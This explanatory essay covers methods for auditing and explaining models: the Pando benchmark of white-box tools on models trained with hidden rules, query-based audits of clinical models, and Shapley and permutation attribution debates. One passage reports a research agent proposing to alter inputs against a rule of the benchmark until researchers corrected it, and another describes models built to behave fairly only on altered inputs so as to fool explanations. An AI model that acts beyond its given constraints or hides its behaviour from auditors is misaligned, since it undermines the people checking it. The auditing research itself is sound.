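| Nearest neighbour | 65.1 | 64.7 | 66.0 | – | – | – |

All figures are percentages. The 90% confidence intervals extend at most 2.4 points either way for accuracy and 4.3 points for F1.

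Asking the model for explanations worked best when they were true. When they were false, asking did slightly worse than using the ten answers alone, and the resulting rules included the misleading fields in 21.8% of cases, compared with an expected 15.2%. Asking also helped a little with models that had no training in explanation, so training on answers without explanations reduces what an investigator can learn by asking but doesn't always eliminate it.

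Accuracy was 3.7 to 6.4 points higher with RelP than with the ten answers alone, depending on the kind of training, and just under 3 points higher with ordinary gradients. None of the other white-box tools improved accuracy by more than half a point, and circuit tracing lowered it by 2.3 points for models with true explanations. The readings from these other tools depended mainly on which field they described, whereas the gradient scores also depended on whether the model used that field.

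The gradient methods helped more with finding the right fields than with predicting answers. For models without explanations, RelP improved F1 by 16.8 points but accuracy by only 4.7. The difference was greatest for four-field rules, where RelP raised F1 from 34.0% to 56.7% and accuracy from 57.2% to 60.8%. A four-field tree has 15 tests, each with its own threshold or value, and 16 branches. An investigator who knows which fields it uses still can't tell what happens in a branch that none of the ten inputs reaches. Altered inputs would be most useful here, because an investigator who already knew the four fields could use every query to find out how they combine.

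White-box information also helped more when there were fewer labelled inputs. With only three labelled inputs, RelP led by 10.1 to 10.3 points for models with false explanations or none. Zhong and colleagues also tried 5, 20 and 50. All methods improved with more inputs and the gaps between them shrank, but the ranking stayed the same.

The tree vote used the same ten answers as GPT-5.1 and no white-box information, yet it was 2.1 points more accurate for models without explanations. For models with false explanations, it came within 0.2 points of RelP. So GPT-5.1 doesn't use all the information in the ten answers, and part of RelP's advantage may come from helping it use evidence it already had. Proposition 2.1 compares the best possible predictors, so it can't separate this effect from the effect of new information. The tree vote does have an unfair advantage, since it relies on the rule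 being a decision tree over at most four fields, which GPT-5.1 doesn't know. But RelP identified the fields better than the tree vote in every case, so its readings do seem to contain new information.

Shared inputs don't remove every source of variation. *How to train your model organism* ran the RelP method five times on one model with a three-field rule, and accuracy ranged from 47% to 87% because GPT-5.1 wrote a different rule almost every time. On a model with a one-field rule, all five runs scored 100%. Averaging over 240 models removes most of this variation, but a comparison on a handful of models could easily mislead.

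In the same paper, researchers retrained 80 of the car models on the same rules with a gentler method, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The original models had lost about 14% of the base model's score on a test of chat quality, and the retrained ones lost much less. When the researchers repeated the *Pando* test on both sets, the logit lens tended to gain the most on models whose general abilities had recovered the most. The logit lens may have done poorly in *Pando* partly because the original training had damaged the models. Giving every method the same inputs can't correct for that, because the damage may affect some tools more than others.

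### A research agent proposes altered inputs

Zhong and colleagues also tested whether an AI agent could find a better method. They gave the task to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which produced and tested 78 variants in about 25.5 hours for roughly $600. It started from a method that combined self-explanations with ordinary gradients and developed its variants on car models without explanation training.

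Several of its improvements made better use of the ten inputs. One version listed how field values differed between the cars that got a yes and those that got a no. Another searched for simple one-field rules that fit the ten answers and gave them to GPT-5.1 as candidates. Accuracy on the 40 models used for development rose from 78.0% to 83.4%. More than 45 other attempts failed, including several with sparse autoencoders and one with attention weights.

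The agent once proposed changing the values of input fields and running the model on the modified inputs. The researchers told it that this would violate the "no new/modified inputs" rule. They intervened 22 times during the search, mostly to restart the agent or fix technical problems, and they classify only this intervention as clarifying a constraint. They had allowed the agent to rewrite the prompts and parts of the underlying software, but not the ten inputs.

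Within these limits, the final method did slightly better than RelP. Across the car models, its accuracy was 82.7% and its F1 was 85.0%, compared with 80.7% and 80.1% for RelP. On the film and policy models, its accuracy was 1.4 points higher. Zhong and colleagues note that most of these gains are within the margin of error and suggest that larger gains may require substantially new methods.

That conclusion applies to methods that obey the rule. Altering inputs is an old method, and the agent thought of it without help, but nobody measured how much it would have added. The model that uses colour, horsepower and drivetrain gives some indication. The final method's white-box scores ranked horsepower second of the ten fields, at 12.4, behind drivetrain at 14.2 and ahead of colour at 7.7. GPT-5.1 still left horsepower out, because a simpler rule with the other two fields explained most of the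 ten answers and it was following instructions to start simple. The method had no way to test whether the model used horsepower.

### Reasons for the rule

The main reason Zhong and colleagues give for fixing the inputs is to compare methods fairly. In the benchmark's code repository, they state that every method gets the same labelled inputs and that the main experiments don't allow "active sampling", or choosing inputs during the test. They contrast this with AuditBench, another collection of models with hidden behaviours, which doesn't limit the number of black-box queries.

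The benchmark's designers have also considered letting each method query the model on any prompts, up to a fixed number. They object that some strategies for picking prompts are better than others, so differences in strategy would confound the comparison. A white-box tool with a poor strategy could lose to a black-box method with a good one, and the result would be weak evidence about the tool itself.

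This is a good reason not to let each method choose its own inputs, but it doesn't rule out altered inputs. The designers could have altered the ten cars themselves and given every method the same copies. All methods would still have had the same evidence, without needing any skill at choosing inputs. Zhong and colleagues don't discuss this option.

One possible reason to forbid altering the inputs is that it would make the test too easy, though this is an inference and not something they state. For a one-field rule, a suitable set of altered copies would show which field matters without any white-box tool. More generally, if D determines the rule, the mutual information in Proposition 2.1 is zero and W can't improve anything. A benchmark for measuring white-box tools therefore needs cases in which the inputs and answers don't fully determine the rule. The results fit this explanation, since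 RelP's lead was largest with three labelled inputs and shrank as the number grew.

Fixing the inputs probably also makes comparisons more precise. Zhong and colleagues mention that their design allows paired comparisons of two methods on the same model. They don't quantify the advantage, but a simple calculation shows why sharing the inputs matters. If the eight branches of a three-field rule are equally likely, ten random inputs miss at most one branch about 25% of the time and miss three or more about 32% of the time. If each method drew its own ten inputs, one could win on a given model through a lucky draw. This luck would largely cancel out over 240 models, so the more serious problem is a difference in skill at choosing inputs, which would persist.

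The common objection that altered inputs describe things that don't occur can't explain the ban, because the original inputs in *Pando* are just as artificial. Zhong and colleagues don't say outright that the program draws the fields independently, but they describe no dependence between them, and the cars look as if it does. One of the ten labelled cars for the fuel-economy model, for example, is a used three-seat Toyota from 2019 that has 563 horsepower and gets 58 miles to the gallon.

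If the fields are independent and both values of each two-valued field are equally likely, the program was as likely to produce the 2006 Toyota with 59 mpg as with 29. The researchers balance the test set so that half of the answers are yes, which changes these odds slightly. If a rule gives yes for 40% of cars, balancing makes each yes-car 1.25 times as likely to appear and each no-car 0.83 times as likely. So even when an alteration flips the answer, the original car is at most 1.5 times as likely to appear as the altered one. Altered cars are ordinary inputs for these models, which trained on 100,000 others like them.

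The designers also alter inputs themselves. To determine which fields each model uses, they change one field at a time and check whether the model's answer changes. They therefore trust answers to altered inputs as evidence about the model, and withhold them only from the methods under test.

### Auditors who choose their questions

One objection to the rule is that real auditors choose what to test. Someone who suspects that a lender's model uses religion would test two versions of the same application rather than rely on ten random applications. A method's rank on fixed inputs might not predict how useful it is to such a person.

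Zhong and colleagues accept much of this. They list as a limitation of their benchmark that investigators can't choose queries in response to earlier answers, and they name chosen queries as a next step. They also concede that real audits are more complex and warn that success on the benchmark doesn't guarantee success on harder tasks.

*Pando* still treats the failures as informative. Its rules are short, its fields have names, and the researchers know the right answer. If most white-box tools add nothing even here, the paper argues, real audits will be at least as difficult. This is a reasonable argument about the complexity of the rules, but it doesn't apply to the choice of inputs, where a real auditor often has the easier task. Poor results with ten random inputs don't show that the task is at least as hard for someone who can run thousands of chosen ones.

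A test on medical models shows how much an investigator can find with unrestricted queries. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial to predict death or disability. They made three copies of each model and planted one flaw in each copy. For example, a copy might underestimate the risk for patients who met two or three particular conditions, or treat an established risk factor as protective. They had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audit all 32 models three times each without telling it that some contained planted flaws.

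GPT-6 Astra could write code to run a model on any made-up patients and return the predictions, but it couldn't see the model's internals. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits. It also reported many other problems, and 60% of the 1,089 reports that a program could check failed the test Liu and Yang had specified in advance. Most of the failed reports described real but small irregularities, but 15% of the checkable reports described something that wasn't in the model.

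These results aren't directly comparable with those from *Pando*. The medical models returned a precise risk score for each patient, which reveals much more than a yes or no. The auditor used a median of 12 tool calls per audit, but a single call could contain many patients. Even so, the study supports the objection. An auditor that could query freely had little trouble with rules over two or three conditions, which are hard to recover from ten random answers.

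The study also lends some support to fixed inputs as a way of comparing tools. For two of the neural networks, Liu and Yang ran further audits in which GPT-6 Astra could see the network's weights as well as query it. It wrote a simplified formula for each network, and the formulas reproduced 95.1% of the variation in the networks' risk scores with the weights and 94.7% without them. Two networks are too few for a firm conclusion, but the weights seem to have added almost nothing when GPT-6 Astra could query freely, so this comparison is little help in judging how well it can read weights.

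Liu and Yang also encountered the confounder that concerns *Pando*'s designers. As a baseline for GPT-6 Astra, they wrote a conventional program that audited the same models through queries. In an early trial on simulated data, it found none of the planted patient groups. After they changed how it searched for groups and measured their effect, it found all 24 flaws in the real test, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 96% of its audits. The program's access to the models had not changed. If Liu and Yang had kept the original version, GPT-6 Astra would probably have looked far better than conventional auditing, but the difference would have come from a search strategy that they were able to fix.

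## The case for using only observed inputs

*Pando*'s fixed-input rule makes comparisons fair whether or not the inputs are realistic. Some statisticians object to altered inputs for a different reason, which applies even when one investigator studies one model. In *Variable importance without impossible data*, Mase, Owen and Seiler argue that people can't trust an explanation of a decision if it relies on inputs that could never occur. Besides the patient with impossible blood pressure readings, they mention a person who lives in both Idaho and Los Angeles County and one who finished high school before being born.

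Many explanation methods combine field values from different records, which inevitably produces some unrealistic inputs, even if nobody intends it. If a program gives the youngest defendant in a court's files the longest list of prior arrests, the resulting record is unlike any in the model's training data, so the model's prediction may be meaningless. The owner of an unfair model can exploit this by making the model behave fairly only on unrealistic inputs, which causes some popular methods to produce misleading explanations.

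Mase and colleagues use only inputs that occur in the collected data. Screening out impossible combinations would be an obvious alternative, but they think nobody can reliably tell from a sample which combinations are impossible.

Supporters of using only observed inputs also point out that a field's importance depends on who is in the data. About 3% of people immunised against measles catch it if exposed. Suppose that 90% of unimmunised people do, and that nobody catches it without exposure. Exposure then matters more in a population where almost nobody is immunised or exposed, while immunisation matters more where almost everyone is both. The risk for each combination is the same in both populations, so knowing how a model responds to every combination isn't enough to determine which field matters more.

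### How cohort Shapley works

Their method, cohort Shapley, explains the prediction for one target, such as a particular loan applicant. It needs only a set of recorded inputs and the model's prediction for each.

A person first decides, for each field, which values count as similar to the target's. For a two-valued field this usually means the same value, and for a number such as age it might mean the same age band. The cohort for a set of fields S contains every record that is similar to the target on all the fields in S, and v(S) is the model's average prediction for that cohort. When S is empty, the cohort contains every record.

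The calculation then adds one field at a time. Each new field narrows the cohort, and the field gets credit for the resulting change in the average. The change can depend on which fields came earlier, so the method averages it over all possible orders. With d fields there are d! orders, and the credit for field j is

φⱼ = (1/d!) · Σ [v(S with j added) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all orders and S is the set of fields that come before j in each. This is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a team's earnings among its members. It is the only division that meets four conditions:

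- The credits add up to the total.
- A member who never changes the earnings gets nothing.
- Members who always contribute equally get equal credit.
- When a team plays two games, each member's credit for the pair is the sum of the credits for each.

Mase and colleagues illustrate the method with three fields that can each be 0 or 1. The model calculates f₁ = x₁ − 2x₂ and does not use x₃. The target is row 1.

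| Row | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | f₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (target) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The average output is −1/2 and the target's output is 0, so the three credits must add up to 1/2. The next table gives the average for every cohort, first with all eight rows and then without row 7.

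| Fields matched | Rows in the cohort | Average, all rows | Average without row 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1–8 | −1/2 | −3/7 |
| x₁ | 1, 2, 3, 4 | −1 | −1 |
| x₂ | 1, 2, 5, 6 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₃ | 1, 3, 5, 7 | −1/2 | −1/3 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 1, 2 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ and x₃ | 1, 3 | −1 | −1 |
| x₂ and x₃ | 1, 5 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| All three | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With all eight rows, matching on x₁ lowers the average by 0.5 in every order, matching on x₂ raises it by 1, and matching on x₃ never changes it, so the credits are −0.5, 1 and 0.

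Now suppose row 7, the combination (1, 1, 0), is impossible and never appears in the data. In two of the six orders x₃ comes first, and the average rises from −3/7 to −1/3, an increase of 2/21. In the other four orders x₃ changes nothing. The credit for x₃ is therefore (2/6) · (2/21) = 2/63, or about 0.03, although the model never uses it. The other two credits become about −0.55 and 0.95. Row 7 had a below-average output, so without it the rows where x₃ is 0 have a slightly higher average than the rest, which makes x₃ a weak clue to the model's output.

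A second model, f₂ = x₁x₂(1 − x₃), shows the benefit of leaving out impossible rows. Its output is 1 for row 7, which cannot occur, and 0 for every other row. With all eight rows, the credits are −1/12, −1/12 and 1/24. Without row 7, they are all zero, because the output is the same for every input that can occur. Someone who altered inputs freely would correctly find that the model responds to all three fields, but this response never affects a real case.

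### Credit for a field that the model never uses

Janzing and colleagues consider it a mistake to give any credit to a field that the model ignores. In their simplest example, the model outputs x₁ and ignores x₂. Each field is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the two always match. Suppose both are 1. If we learn x₂ first, the average output rises from 1/2 to 1, because x₁ must also be 1. If we learn x₁ first, x₂ adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, the ignored field gets a credit of 1/4.

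Janzing and colleagues attribute the mistake to confusing observation with intervention. If someone sets x₂ to 1 and lets x₁ vary as usual, the average output stays at 1/2, so x₂ gets no credit. Interventional Shapley values follow this approach, combining the target's values for some fields with other records' values for the rest, even when the combination is unrealistic. Conditional Shapley values, which include cohort Shapley, instead average over cases that resemble the target.

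In the example without row 7, the interventional credits are −3/7, 6/7 and 0. The unused field gets no credit, but the calculation puts the target's x₃ into row 8, which creates the impossible row 7.

Janzing and colleagues also compared the two versions on linear models, including 1,000 runs with smartphone sensor data, and the interventional credits had smaller errors. However, they defined a field's correct credit as its coefficient times the distance of its value from the average. The interventional version calculates exactly this for a linear model, so the test can't show which definition is better. Mase and colleagues argue more generally that attribution methods differ mainly in how they define importance, so testing how well they recover the "true" credits can't show which method is right.

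Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice depends on the purpose. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, using a US health survey of 25,535 people. The model didn't use body mass index (BMI), and the interventional version gave BMI no credit. The conditional version gave BMI some credit and the other fields less, because BMI correlates with them.

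Chen and colleagues recommend the interventional version for loan applicants who want to know what to change. They trained a model on data from the lender LendingClub, ranked each applicant's fields by credit and set up to ten of them to their average values. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the interventional ranking. This is unsurprising because in this kind of model the interventional credit equals the change in the log-odds of default when a field moves to its average. The test also changed only the model's inputs, and Karimi and colleagues showed that the effect may differ when people change their actual circumstances.

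For scientific discovery, Chen and colleagues prefer the conditional version. They took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then trained a linear model that tends to use only a few genes from a correlated group. The conditional ranking included more of the 40 genes because it also gave credit to genes the model didn't use. Another option is to train the model with a different penalty, the elastic net, which spreads its weight across correlated genes.

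*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) says the two versions answer different questions. The interventional version measures how the prediction would change if someone set a field to a baseline value, while the conditional version measures how the expected prediction changes when someone learns the field's value. The two agree only when the fields are independent. The dispute would therefore matter little for the cars in *Pando*, whose fields are almost independent, but it matters for most real records.

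*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025), which concerns systems trained by trial and error, questions the value of guaranteeing that unused fields get no credit. It argues that most models use every available field to some degree, so truly unused fields are rare, while a system's response to a state that can't exist is uninterpretable. *Null importance* (2026) notes that the meaning of a zero credit depends on how one defines v(S), and that a zero doesn't prove the field contributed nothing. Positive and negative changes can cancel out when the method averages over orders.

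Mase and colleagues accept that telling a loan applicant to change an unused field would be bad advice. They want to credit such fields because a model without race as an input can still discriminate by race through fields that correlate with it. Hama, Mase and Owen (2023), in *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data*, give redlining as a reason to credit unused fields. Redlining means refusing services to certain neighbourhoods, often because of the residents' race. A method that always gives unused fields zero credit can't directly reveal that a model's decisions correlate with race when race isn't an input.

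The credit therefore accurately describes how a model's answers vary among the people on record, but it is a mistake to conclude from it that the model uses the field. Recorded answers alone can't always show whether it does. In the earlier example of the car dealer's files, cohort Shapley would give the same credits for the model that relies on fuel economy and the one that relies on horsepower, because their recorded answers are the same.

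An investigator who can query the model can use both kinds of evidence. They can alter fields to find out which ones the model uses, and check the data to see how those fields relate to race. Chen and colleagues note that a simple correlation analysis can identify proxies.

Conditional credits have another drawback when fields are closely related. Chen and colleagues use the model x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, where every field averages 0 and equals 1 for the target. If the fields are independent, the credits are 1, 2 and 3. If x₂ and x₃ have a correlation of 0.8, the credits become 1, 2.4 and 2.6. Mase and colleagues warn that two strongly related fields can split the credit so that both look unimportant. Including a proxy for race in the analysis can therefore make race look less important than it is.

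The debate was still going on when *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) appeared. Users often get the interventional version without choosing it. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), it is the default in recent releases of widely used tools such as TreeSHAP, which explains models made of decision trees.

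### Race and the COMPAS predictions

Sometimes an investigator has only recorded predictions. COMPAS, a commercial tool from Northpointe, estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Outside researchers can't query it because the model is proprietary. In 2016 Julia Angwin and colleagues published the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, along with data on whether police arrested them again within two years. Even with unlimited queries, researchers couldn't test the effect of altering the race field, because COMPAS doesn't use race as an input.

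Mase and colleagues analysed the 5,278 Black and white defendants in this dataset using five fields: race, gender, age band, number of prior arrests, and whether the charge was a felony. Race had a positive credit in the risk prediction for every Black defendant and a negative credit for every white defendant.

They also applied the method to COMPAS's errors. They defined the error as the outcome minus the prediction, with each coded as 1 for reoffending and 0 for not reoffending. The error is therefore −1 for someone wrongly expected to reoffend, 1 for someone wrongly expected not to, and 0 for a correct prediction. On average, race contributed −0.036 to the error for Black defendants and 0.054 for white defendants. Black defendants reoffended less often than COMPAS predicted, and white defendants more often.

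| Average contribution to the error | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.058 | 0.042 | −0.037 | −0.031 |
| Gender | 0.023 | −0.082 | 0.018 | −0.083 |

To estimate the uncertainty, the researchers recalculated the results 1,000 times with random weights on the defendants. The race effects remained clearly different from zero for both men and women.

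Researchers could not have used altered inputs to study these errors, because there is no real outcome to compare with a model's prediction for an invented defendant. Hama and colleagues give this as a reason to use recorded data even when the model is available.

Cohort Shapley is useful mainly because it gives an estimate for each individual. It is hardly needed for the group averages, since the average errors were −0.035 for Black defendants and 0.054 for white defendants before any attribution. The individual estimates show, for example, that the effects of race differ more clearly between Black and white men than between Black and white women. However, they are much less certain than the group estimates.

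The analysis doesn't explain how COMPAS arrives at its scores. Northpointe's model uses more fields than the public data contain, so the analysis may attribute to race differences that come from the missing fields. Mase and colleagues say that they chose the data as a familiar benchmark and that the data are probably inadequate for judging the tool's merits. They also cite work by Rudin, Wang and Coker, who found no evidence that the scores depend on race except through age and criminal history. A model that relied on age alone would show the same racial differences in error rates.

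### Too many fields and too few records

The COMPAS data suit cohort Shapley because they contain many people and few fields. The five fields have 120 possible combinations, an average of about 44 defendants per combination. If the same data had ten two-valued fields, there would be 1,024 combinations and about five defendants for each.

With only ten labelled cars, as in *Pando*, a cohort would shrink to just the target car after a few fields. If each field divides the cars evenly, fewer than one of the nine other cars will match the target on four fields, on average. Once the target is alone, adding another field can't change the cohort's average, so fields that come late in an order get no credit even if the model relies on them.

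The exact method also requires much more computation as the number of fields grows. With d fields, it needs d · 2ᵈ⁻¹ differences between cohort averages, which is 80 for five fields but more than 10 million for twenty. Hama and colleagues developed an approximation whose computation grows only in proportion to the number of records times the number of fields. It performed nearly as well as the exact method on a physics problem with 16 fields, and they also applied it to a chemistry problem with 1,024.

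Someone also has to decide which values are similar. Mase and colleagues acknowledge this burden but prefer it to training a second opaque model to estimate which inputs are realistic. People affected by a decision can at least see whom the method compared them with. The researchers also concede that some inputs that haven't yet occurred are possible and could be useful, and their method excludes these along with the impossible ones.

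### Rule of Thumb and other methods without queries

Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, propose a faster way to explain recorded predictions. They measure how much knowing a field's value helps to predict the system's answer. For any set J of known fields, they approximate the answer C(x) as

C(x) ≈ F(G + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ)), summed over the fields j in J

Here G is a constant that gives the best guess when no fields are known, and fⱼ(xⱼ) is the score for the value of field j. For yes-or-no answers, F converts the total into a probability. During training, the method hides fields at random so that the scores give a reasonable estimate from whichever fields remain. The size of a score shows how important the value is, and the sign shows which answer the value supports.

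Rawal and colleagues compared their method, Rule of Thumb, with SHAP, a popular package for calculating Shapley values, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the original model's outputs for altered copies of an input. By default, SHAP makes 500 additional queries for each prediction it explains and LIME makes 5,000, while Rule of Thumb makes none. On a language model that predicts court rulings, Rule of Thumb took 1,160 seconds to produce its first explanation and less than 0.1 milliseconds for each later one, while SHAP took an average of 1,320 seconds per explanation.

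The researchers call Rule of Thumb the first method of its general type to explain individual predictions by how informative each field is, but cohort Shapley, which dates from 2019, already did this. The two methods can also give different results, because Rule of Thumb adds up separate scores and can't represent interactions. Suppose a model outputs yes when exactly one of two fields is on, and all four combinations are equally common. Neither field alone helps predict the output, so Rule of Thumb gives both a score of zero. For a target with both fields off, cohort Shapley gives each a credit of −1/4.

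Rawal and colleagues tested their method on Amazon's product rankings, which they couldn't query. A common workaround is to train a "mimic" model on recorded outputs and then alter the mimic's inputs. The news organisation The Markup had trained such a model in an earlier audit. Rawal and colleagues trained several alternatives with similar accuracy, between 69% and 72%, and found that SHAP and LIME ranked the fields differently depending on the mimic. Amazon could therefore dispute an audit by pointing to another mimic that fits about as well.

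When Rule of Thumb was applied directly to the recorded rankings, the most important field was whether the product was an Amazon brand. The method also gave high importance to whether Amazon was the seller, which the explanations of the mimics had missed. Using the method this way avoids choosing a mimic, but someone still has to choose the form of the scoring functions. The result is also only an association, since products sold by Amazon may differ from others in ways the data don't record. Rawal and colleagues argue that it could still help regulators, because the EU's Digital Markets Act doesn't strictly require proof of a causal link.

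Working from recorded answers protects against models designed to behave differently on altered inputs. In each of ten experiments with such models, Rule of Thumb identified the hidden sensitive field as most important in more than 89% of explanations. SHAP and LIME did so in more than 5% of explanations only once.

Another experiment shows how the method can mislead someone who wants to understand the model. Rawal and colleagues transformed a medical dataset so that age no longer correlated with diabetes, then trained a model on it. Rule of Thumb gave age almost no importance, while SHAP and LIME gave it some. The researchers count Rule of Thumb's result as a success because they wanted to learn about diabetes. But the model's output changed when SHAP and LIME altered age, which someone investigating the model would want to know. This reverses the dispute over unused fields, because here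 a field that affects the output gets almost no credit.

Investigators who can't query a model can't choose explanations that are true to the model. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) presents another method that uses only data and predictions, and describes its explanations as true to the data "by necessity". Regulators may be in the same position. Rawal and colleagues interpret Article 74 of the EU AI Act as giving regulators access to test data and recorded outputs, but not always the right to run new inputs through the model. A regulator with only those records could find that a lender's decisions vary with race, but couldn't submit an altered application to find out which field was responsible.

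## Whether answers to unrealistic inputs explain answers to real ones

If the regulator could submit the altered loan application, the answer would be a fact about the lender's model. But it could be a poor guide to the model's decisions about real applicants if the altered application is unlike anything in the training data. People who favour free alteration want an explanation to cover whatever the model would do. Those who favour observed inputs want it to cover only what the model does in use, and they see its behaviour elsewhere as largely an accident of training.

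### Two correlated fields

Training fits a model's answers to the training data, so the data constrain its answers only near the inputs they contain. On an off-distribution input, one unlike those found in training or in use, the model's answer depends on how that kind of model extrapolates.

For example, suppose that two fields, x₁ and x₂, are always equal and lie between 0 and 1, and that the right answer is x₁. The formulas x₁, x₂ and 3x₁ − 2x₂ are all perfectly accurate on real records, and more data of the same kind would never distinguish them. But on a made-up input with x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.1, they give 0.9, 0.1 and 2.5.

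Permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001, creates many such inputs. An investigator shuffles the values of one field among the records, leaves the other fields alone and runs the model again. The field's importance is

average error with the field shuffled − average error on the real records

*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that uses gender and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy field tests the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

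They also prove that, for a linear model and squared error, shuffling a field gives it an average importance of 2b² times its variance, where b is its coefficient. If x₁ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, its variance is 1/12, so its importance is about 0.17 in the formula x₁, zero in the formula x₂ and 1.5 in the formula 3x₁ − 2x₂. Each score is correct for its formula, but all three formulas give the same prediction on every real record, because x₁ and x₂ are equal there.

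More flexible models can also be unreliable on inputs far from their training data. A random forest averages many decision trees, each of which predicts the average outcome of the training records in the same branch as the input. Hooker and Mentch trained forests on 200 records with two fields, x₁ and x₂, that had a correlation of 0.9. Only x₁ affected the outcome, and no record combined a high x₁ with a low x₂. For such an input, some trees use records in which both fields are high, and others use records in which both are low. Lowering x₂ while x₁ stays high therefore lowers the forest's prediction, even though x₂ has no effect on the outcome. Hooker and Mentch also trained 100 small neural networks on similar data and found that their predictions varied more the further an input was from the data.

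In a larger test, they generated 2,000 records with ten fields and an outcome equal to a weighted sum of the fields plus a little noise. Five fields had a weight of 1, and the others had weights of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. When the fields were independent, shuffling ranked them by weight for a linear model, a random forest and a neural network. The researchers then made two of the fields with a weight of 1 correlate at 0.9. For the forest and the network, shuffling ranked those two above the other three fields with the same weight, and often above the field with a weight of 1.2. For the linear model, the ranking stayed correct. In a variant of the test, more data reduced the effect but didn't remove it when the correlation was high.

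"Right" here means matching the weights that generated the data. The high score is accurate about the forest if the forest responds to x₂ in places without data. But it is a mistake to treat the score as evidence of how the outcome depends on x₂, or of how the forest treats real records.

### Restricting the shuffle

Hooker and Mentch recommend removing or shuffling the field and training a new model, or drawing new values that are plausible given the other fields. In hourly bicycle rental data, temperature looked important when they shuffled it and used the original forest, but unimportant when they trained a new forest on the shuffled data. These remedies require extra work, and Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2021) state in the subtitle of *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation* that variable importance "requires at least one more model". If the extra model is a retrained version, the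 result no longer describes only the model under investigation.

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, keep the original model and propose three ways to alter its inputs less drastically:

- **Shuffling the residuals.** The investigator predicts a field from the other fields and shuffles only the prediction errors. If a car's other fields suggest 18 mpg and another car's error was 3, the new value is 21. To keep new values within the observed range, the method first converts each field to a bell-curve scale and converts it back at the end.
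- **Knockoffs.** The investigator replaces the field with an artificial copy that has the same relationships with the other fields, using the same conversion.
- **Short steps.** The investigator divides the field's range into intervals and moves each record only to the two ends of its own interval.

The first two methods provably preserve the original distribution if the converted fields jointly follow a normal distribution. Real data may not meet this condition.

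They repeated the ten-field test 50 times. The correct restricted importance of each of the two correlated fields is 0.033 at a correlation of 0.9, compared with 0.167 when the fields are independent. Residual shuffling and knockoffs came close to 0.033 for the linear model and the neural network, but their results for the forest varied more. The short-step method did worse, with one of its two scores ranking the fields wrongly and the other treating the correlated fields as independent.

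However, extrapolation errors don't explain most of the fall from 0.167 to 0.033. By Hooker and Mentch's formula, ordinary shuffling gives 0.167 even for the true weighted sum, which is correct everywhere. The restricted score is lower because it measures only what a field adds to the information in the other fields, and two strongly correlated fields add little to each other. In this test, the unrestricted scores for the linear model and the network stayed close to 0.167. Only the forest's scores rose above it, which suggests extrapolation.

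Extrapolation is easier to see in the paper's analysis of 506 records of Boston house prices. A linear regression with interaction terms predicted prices well on test data. Shuffling ZN, a field about land zoned for large plots, increased the mean squared error by about 220. Guessing the average price for every house would give an error of 84, so the model did much worse on the shuffled inputs than that guess would. The importance of ZN fell to 0.72 with residual shuffling but only to 54 with knockoffs, so the choice between these two restricted methods changed the result by a factor of 75.

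SHAP, which also mixes values from different records, had the same problem with this model. For a house priced at 8.8, for which the model predicted 6.0, SHAP credited the tax rate with 448. The altered inputs used to compute this credit included one for which the model predicted a price of −1,000. An investigator can spot such failures by plotting the predictions for altered inputs next to those for real ones, as Borgonovo and colleagues do.

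The type of model does not reliably predict how serious the problem will be. The random forest was the most affected model in the ten-field test, but on the Boston data it was much less affected than the others. For the neural network, unrestricted shuffling made one field's importance about four times as high as residual shuffling did, though some of that gap may again come from the different definition of importance.

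### Text with words removed

A common way to explain a text classifier is to remove words and measure how far the model's confidence falls. But a sentence with half its words missing is unlike ordinary text, and the placeholder for a missing word may never have appeared in the model's training data.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that if a trained model's prediction changes when someone replaces words in its input, the replacement clearly caused the change. A model trained on such inputs might have answered differently, but it would be a different model. They therefore reject the common objection to this method that nobody can tell whether the model's confidence fell because the input lost information or because it looked strange.

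Their own objection is that people expect a word's importance to reflect what the model learned from its data, but on inputs unlike the training data, the model's answer may depend on its random starting weights. The researchers call such explanations "socially misaligned", Jacovi and Goldberg's term for explanations that convey something other than what people expect.

They illustrate this with a model that learns whether single words are positive or negative. To explain its answer for "superb", an investigator replaces the word with the placeholder, which never occurred in training. Two copies of the model, trained from different random starting points, might both give "superb" a 97% chance of being positive. If one copy gives the placeholder 60% and the other 10%, the importance of "superb" is 37 points in the first copy and 87 in the second. Both copies learned the same thing about "superb",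 so the difference comes entirely from their answers to the placeholder.

As a remedy, Hase and colleagues propose training the model on texts with words removed. For every training text, they add a copy with the same label that keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. Across six datasets, this lowered accuracy on ordinary text by an average of 0.7 percentage points. It raised accuracy on text with words removed by as much as 22.9 points.

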